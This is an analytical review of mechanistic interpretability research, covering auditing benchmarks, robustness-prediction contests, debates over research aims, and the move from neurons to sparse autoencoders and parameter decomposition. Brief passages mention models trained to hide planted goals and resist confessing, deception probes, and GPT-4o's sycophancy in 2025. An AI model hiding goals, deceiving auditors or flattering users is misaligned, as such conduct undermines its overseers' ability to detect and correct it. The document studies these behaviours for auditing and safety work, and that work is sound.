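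Both benchmarks use planted behaviour. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to manage a real audit. That seems reasonable for their tools, but a secret added by brief extra training may leave different traces from one learned throughout training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

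### Predicting when a model will fail

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, announced for 2026, that uses behaviour nobody planted in the models. It is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in which language models solve difficult maths problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renaming the variables, adding irrelevant facts or introducing typing errors. They must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. In the organisers' trials, rephrasing one geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent.

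A case counts as "not robust" if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and the organisers leave out borderline cases. A method's score is the share of correct predictions on 30 private problems, which makes about 240 cases with at least eight models. The same problems recur with every model, so the cases aren't independent. Even if they were, a method with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would usually score between 64 and 76 per cent, so small gaps on the leaderboard will mean little.

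The final leaderboard is due on 1 December 2026. The organisers have tried two simple methods on one model. Guessing would score 50 per cent, a probe on the model's activations scored about 58, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning scored about 69. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 points, so the two ranges overlap and the second method may not be better.

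The contest is about interpretability, but entrants may use token probabilities and other signals that don't require looking inside the model, so it tests whether interpretability is needed. Štefánik and colleagues assume that a model's outward behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough. That assumption will look doubtful if a method based on confidence alone wins. Such a method would still help a company choose between models, but it wouldn't explain why a model fails when someone renames the variable $x$.

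### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that when research can be judged either by how much it improves understanding or by how much it improves a chosen measure, the second standard tends to take over. Researchers who work with a model's internals spend extra effort on them and then have to outperform researchers who don't. Research then survives if it improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned something about the model.

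The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool Anthropic presented in May 2026 that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic cautions that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the tool might describe something that isn't there. An auditor could win games with such a tool and still be wrong about what a particular activation contains.

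The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving the measured result. This seems too strict, because one experiment can serve both purposes. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, which would be both a practical result and a test of the explanation. Google DeepMind accepts such predictions as proxy tasks, as long as understanding the behaviour would serve a North Star. Much research on circuits already meets that standard, and the team mainly objects to which behaviours researchers choose to study.

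A deeper objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) makes a similar point about neural networks, which people once mocked as a dead end, and about number theory, which had little use before modern encryption. These examples show that dismissing a field can be a serious mistake, but not how often unfashionable research proves useful, because they leave out the fields that led nowhere.

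Potts also answers the complaint that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and research on induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Some of his other examples count as interpretability only under a broad definition. One is the informal study of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped models handle longer texts.

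Potts concedes more on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used the model's circuits or activations to find or fix it. Potts said in August 2025 that he still had no example of interpretability improving safety, though Anthropic's later work on Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable candidate. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the short term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

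### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. Someone with a proper debugger can see at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

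Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see whether the model performs worse, or test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures his field can think of, so there is plenty of room for progress.

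Gao points to the circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence as a sign of progress. The 2022 version contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this by training new models designed to be simple inside. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the comparison is between different models as well as different methods.

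One commenter asked what full understanding would mean. No person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do.

### Evidence or aims?

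The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and says it would welcome a very complex method that verifiably worked on an important task. It expects curiosity-driven research to remain popular anyway, and wants undecided researchers to choose practical problems. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about aims. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It accepts that a North Star is less useful to someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks. An auditing game could not show that this aim is wrong.

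The remaining disagreement is about evidence, mostly about what future systems will be like. Google DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, so methods that work now would have a good chance of working on them. Gao expects those systems to be different. Gao also considers a smaller, more faithful circuit a sign of progress by itself, while the DeepMind team would want to know what someone could do with it.

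Some results should change researchers' minds. If an internal tool beat the 58 per cent that the best behavioural tool scored in *AuditBench*, especially if it worked on the models trained hardest not to confess, the DeepMind team would have a reason to put more people on such tools. Gao would have a reason to reconsider if his strictest measures stayed at zero for years while simple probes and steering vectors kept working on each new generation of models.

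The most informative experiment would test both forecasts at once. Researchers could choose a simple probe for deception and a detailed explanation of how one model deceives, and write down when they expect each to fail. They would then apply both, unchanged, to the next generation of models. If the probe stopped working and only the explanation had given a warning, that would be the kind of practical success Gao predicts.

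## What survives when one framework replaces another, and how is it recorded?

Gao and Google DeepMind disagree about which methods will still work on the next generation of models. Methods and findings can also fall out of use because researchers give up the framework that produced them. Mechanistic interpretability (MI) has already replaced its basic unit of explanation once and may be doing so again, so we can look at what lasted.

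Progress can be cumulative in three senses. Findings may stay true after people abandon the concepts first used to state them, methods may stay in use, and researchers may stop repeating an error once somebody has exposed it. A field can manage one of these without the others. Knowledge of a method's origin can also be lost while the method stays in use, as when activation patching spread among people who credited the wrong paper for it.

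When researchers adopt a new framework, they may also abandon questions they could answer with the old one. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. According to the phlogiston theory, for example, metals resemble each other because they all contain phlogiston, which their ores lack. Lavoisier's chemistry was better in most respects but had no comparable explanation, and chemists largely stopped asking the question. The loss can be temporary, as it was with the cause of gravity.

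### From neurons to dictionaries

Sharkey divides the history of mechanistic interpretability into "waves", small paradigms within the larger one that the field inherited from neuroscience. He dates the first wave from about 2012 to 2021. Many people in deep learning then doubted that trained networks contained any structure worth finding, so finding and documenting some was a contribution in itself. Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image model detected edges and later layers detected more complex patterns. By 2020, Olah and others were describing features as the fundamental unit of a network, with weights connecting them into circuits.

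Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this wave. Sharkey dates the first observation of one in a deep network to 2016, and credits Olah with stressing in 2018 how much trouble they would cause. Neuroscientists already knew about them as "mixed selectivity", which they had observed perhaps as early as 1998. Olshausen and Field had published on the solution, sparse dictionary learning, in 1996. It is the idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and MI researchers took it up after Elhage and others studied superposition in toy models in 2022.

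Researchers in this second wave still inferred a unit's meaning from the inputs that activate it most, and still deleted components to test their effects. But they dropped the neuron as the basic unit, and so lost the direct account of the weights that the Circuits articles had given. *Weights Read and Write Features* points out that an SAE lists the units active on an input but doesn't directly show which weights create or use them. This looks like a case of Kuhn loss, and parameter decomposition is partly an attempt to reverse it.

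Neurons may also return as a unit of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge work by the research group Transluce arguing that neurons are a less wasteful basis for explanations than people had thought. Neurons beat SAE units in every comparison that Mueller and colleagues ran.

### What went wrong with dictionaries

Researchers solved some problems with SAEs without leaving the framework. One was shrinkage, in which an SAE reports activations as weaker than they are. Suppose an activation has strength $a$ along a single dictionary direction of length 1. With the usual penalty, the SAE picks the $z$ that minimises

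$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, it reports 0.9. A series of papers in 2024 proposed ways round this, and Kuhn would have called such work normal science.

Other anomalies were harder to remove. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries missed some features, while larger ones split a broad unit into several narrow ones. A unit that seemed to represent a concept could also fail to fire on some examples because a narrower unit had absorbed them. Researchers had partial solutions for representations spread over several layers or attention heads, but Sharkey considers those solutions incompatible with one another. He thinks the problems became intolerable when Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks in 2025.

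He suggests, tentatively, that parameter decomposition could become part of a third wave.

| Change | Anomaly behind it | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From neurons to sparse dictionaries, about 2022 | One neuron responds to several unrelated things | Features; reading the most activating inputs; deletion tests | The neuron as the basic unit; a direct account of the weights |
| From dictionaries to weight components, proposed in 2025 | Dictionary units split or go missing, and "feature" has no agreed definition | Superposition; the search for sparse parts; deletion tests | The feature as the basic unit, in favour of the mechanism |

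The first method, from January 2025, needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a replacement that was more practical and also avoided "shrinkage of the learned parameters". A similar problem had affected SAEs, though the causes may differ, and people who had worked on SAEs would have known to look for it.

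### Has parameter decomposition solved the problems?

Requiring the components to add up to the model's weights is not enough to prevent splitting in parameter decomposition, though Sharkey expected it to be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition with a separate component for every training input, each of which reproduces the model's output on that input. One last component supplies the difference between their sum and the model's weights. The full set therefore adds up exactly, but it is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the model works.

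Their 2026 method, VPD, rules this out by requiring that the components a given input doesn't need can be switched on or off in any combination without making the output wrong. Suppose ten invented components each do the whole job of one mechanism, but on different inputs. With only the right one on, the output is correct. If an adversary also switches on four of the others, the output could be five times too large.

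Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of components available from half to four times the number in their main experiment. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They ran a similar test on transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. There, the number of units in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary. Parameter decomposition therefore avoids this anomaly, as promised, at least for small models.

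How well the components reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on. In the main experiment, about 10,000 were in use overall, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The table gives the model's prediction error (its loss) and the share of the original training needed to reach the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
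| All the components | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, with the rest partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the 10 per cent reported for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer, though Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the two models may not be comparable. Their decomposition also fails when an adversary searches long enough for the most damaging combination. The divergence from the model's predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

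In September 2026 a team at the University of Florida tested VPD on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* compares it with transcoders and with the team's own method, ASPD, which ties each weight component to an activation feature (here a unit of a learned dictionary). An AI judge saw five texts, four on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

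| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. The testers were promoting a rival, and they decomposed only one weight matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all 24 matrices inside a small model's layers together. But when the testers ignored weakly important components, which had helped VPD in its inventors' own tests, the scores on the larger models hardly improved. Until someone gets VPD to work on a model of this size, parameter decomposition carries a Kuhn loss of its own, because it doesn't yet give researchers something to study in a model with billions of parameters, as SAEs do.

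### Is it a new wave at all?

Shai doubted that moving from decomposing activations to decomposing parameters was a fundamental change. He had found that Sharkey's description of parameter decomposition read just as well with "activations" in place of "parameters", and he asked why decomposing parameters is so different if mechanistic interpretability already decomposes activations.

Sharkey replied that he had never called it a third wave, only a possible source of ideas for one. Its inventors designed it to solve the second wave's anomalies, so it was bound to resemble the second wave. He also argues that it reverses an assumption by treating computations as more fundamental than representations.

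Later work gives Shai's question more force. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, a weight component reads the input $x$ along a direction $v$ and writes along a direction $u$, and a gate $g$ determines whether it is active. Its contribution to the output is

$$g\,(v^\top x)\,u$$

Ignoring its bias, a simple transcoder unit contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v^\top x)\,u$. This is the same expression, $g\,(v^\top x)\,u$, with $g$ equal to 1 when $v^\top x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper therefore classifies the transcoder, a typical second-wave tool, as a special case of parameter decomposition.

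Unlike transcoders, VPD requires its components to add up to the weights and survive any combination of deletions. ASPD's training objective requires neither, and adding VPD's extra objectives to the transcoder version generally made the results worse. So VPD, which departs most from the second wave, hasn't yet worked on large models, while ASPD, which does work on them, is much closer to what Shai had in mind.

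### Induction heads in three frameworks

The induction head is probably the best example of a finding that has outlasted its original framework. Elhage and others described it in terms of attention heads, Kissane and others found related SAE units, and Christensen and Smith recovered the circuit from the weights of a toy model. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in the parts of their survey on extracting features, on circuits and on how abilities emerge during training.

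ASPD extended the finding to the weights of GPT-2 small. The team gave it no information about known circuits during training. Besides the query and key components in an induction head, it produced a component on the head's output side, which a separate test for induction confirmed. This component passes information to a later head that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name. *Weights Read and Write Features* notes that one component in the head represents "token following a name", although the computation seems to need something as specific as "token after John".

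The first step of the circuit has changed more. In the 2021 account, one head records which token came before each position. Bushnaq and colleagues found a head of this kind in their model, but most of its behaviour came from a pair of weight components, one for queries and one for keys, that extended over several heads. When they removed the interaction between the two components, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended strongly to them. They were studying attention to previous tokens, not induction itself. Still, the claim that the model looks back at the previous token survives the change of framework better than the claim that a particular head does so.

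The new framework, VPD, can't yet express the whole finding as one unit. It groups small components into larger ones if the model tends to need them at the same token. The model may never need the query and key parts of an induction head at the same token, so the grouping would miss the connection between them.

These later studies are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers knew what they hoped to find. The same applies to the circuit that chooses the right name in a sentence, which *Weights Read and Write Features* uses to check its own results. Lan and colleagues point to a comment under a 2022 forum post about that circuit. A researcher had retested it with a stricter method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only a fraction of the model's original preference for the right name. The commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. If part of the circuit is wrong, a new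 method that recovers the same circuit will be wrong about that part too.

### A control that keeps coming back

Researchers have kept using control tests through every change in the unit of analysis so far. In 2018 Adebayo and others randomised a model's weights or its training labels, ran saliency methods again, and showed that a convincing saliency map can be nearly independent of the model it is supposed to explain. NLP researchers found a similar problem when their probes appeared to do well on random embeddings.

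Heap and others ran the same test on SAEs in 2025, training them on transformers with random weights. Lan and colleagues cite the result as a warning that automated labelling can make units look interpretable even in a model that has learned nothing. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a unit reflects something the model learned, though this doesn't make SAEs useless on trained models.

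During the online discussion of that paper, Samuel Marks said the experiment had been done at least three times. So the method had survived, but earlier results hadn't reached everyone who needed them. Repeating a control without knowing about previous attempts wastes effort, though it is better than forgetting the control.

Parameter decomposition research now uses a related control. The ASPD paper tests whether deleting weight components changes only the intended features, which are units of a separately trained SAE. It measures the change in those features relative to the change in all the others, then divides the result by the same measure for an equal number of components deleted at random. On Qwen 3 8B, ASPD scored 6.7 for a single target, while VPD scored 0.9, slightly worse than random deletion.

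These tests probably last because they assume little. A researcher can run a method on a random network without first deciding whether the right unit is a neuron, a direction or a piece of a weight matrix.

### Where the results are kept

Some of what MI researchers produce is easy to pass on. They publish trained dictionaries, which others use for purposes the makers didn't plan. Lieberum and others released SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2024, and a year later Gur-Arieh and others used directions from them to guide edits to a model's weights. Goodfire has released a library for running VPD, and Barez and colleagues published notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey.

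Lan and colleagues distinguish replication, which checks whether the same code gives the same result, from reproduction, which checks whether the claim holds under other conditions. A notebook makes replication easy, but not reproduction. They name two projects that make such work easier to find. Second Look Research produces open-source replications of mechanistic interpretability and safety research. David Bau's laboratory runs ARBOR, where people post questions about reasoning models, share partial results and look for collaborators.

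Much useful knowledge is never formally published, including failed attempts, small corrections and unfinished experiments. If researchers report these at all, they do so in forum comments, Discord servers and threads on X, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. Researchers have little incentive to do better, because checking one figure in somebody else's paper takes time and brings little credit.

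In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed a platform for what they call continuous reviewing. Anyone could post a result of any size, and others could question, extend or correct it at any time. The platform would credit people for partial contributions, much as GitHub does for code. The community would turn practices that prove useful into guidelines, which it would keep revising. Lan and colleagues present the platform as an addition to peer review.

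Their imaginary audit shows what a guideline might catch. A study claims to have found the components that make a medical model label a patient's description "urgent". The evidence is that patching them raises the probability of that word. The auditors instead compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", and much of the effect disappears. To see how this can happen, suppose patching has the following effect:

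| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model is no closer to choosing it over the alternative.

### Tracking what a claim depends on

The most unusual part of the proposal is a graph that links each claim to the particular results and assumptions behind it. A citation usually points to a whole paper, while a link in the graph could point to a single plot. If somebody discredits an assumption, the system marks the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alerts the people who follow those claims.

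The induction component in GPT-2 small shows how this might work. The claim that it performs induction relies partly on earlier work that identified the head as an induction head and partly on the separate test. New doubts about the earlier work would weaken the first link but not the second. Without a graph, a reader would have to notice the doubts and work out for herself how they affect the claim.

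Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic soft logic to estimate how well supported a claim is. In this system every statement has a value between 0 and 1, and two statements that are both required have a joint value of

$$\max(0,\ p + q - 1)$$

If a claim needs one assumption rated 0.9 and another rated 0.8, the joint support is 0.7. If a failed replication reduces the second rating to 0.3, the support falls to 0.2. Somebody has to choose the ratings, and that choice may matter more than the formula. The team wants people to treat the scores as suggestions.

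Researchers also disagree about what a claim depends on, so the proposal lets people make their own versions of a graph, share them and copy each other's. Rival schools could then record exactly which link they dispute without first agreeing on a common standard of evidence.

### Is it too early for standards?

Lan and colleagues reply to five objections. One objection is that only results matter, so guidelines are unnecessary if a method steers a model well. They answer that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the method. Another objection is that standards could discourage new ideas. They propose only minimal requirements, each with a justification, and would let the community remove any that prove arbitrary. They respond similarly to the objection that good practice is hard to define, and would have auditors report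 how uncertain a claim is when nobody can set a sensible threshold.

The remaining two objections are about timing. Some people think the field is too young for standards. The team answers that early drafts would expose disagreements, and that the research will be harder to organise once there is much more of it. Others think techniques change too quickly. The team replies that particular tools are replaced while general approaches such as activation patching and steering remain, just as good programming habits outlast programming languages.

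The history of mechanistic interpretability supports the last reply. Researchers kept using deletion tests and random controls after they stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit, and both are now part of work on weights. But some of the standards the team offers as examples would be much less durable. The team suggests using terms from causal abstraction to define a feature as a component of a high-level causal model that has a specific causal role. Under that definition, a sparse autoencoder unit wouldn't count as a feature until somebody supplied an algorithm that included it. A similar standard adopted in 2021 might have specified neurons as the basic unit.

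The safest rules to adopt early are therefore those that don't mention features, such as running the method on a random network, repeating it with new seeds and reporting the cases where it failed. Lan and colleagues include all three in the guidelines they sketch, and reviewers could start asking for them without a new platform. The dependency graph needs a new platform, and it needs people to maintain it. The team hasn't yet recruited any users and hopes to learn from surveys and workshops whether researchers would take part.
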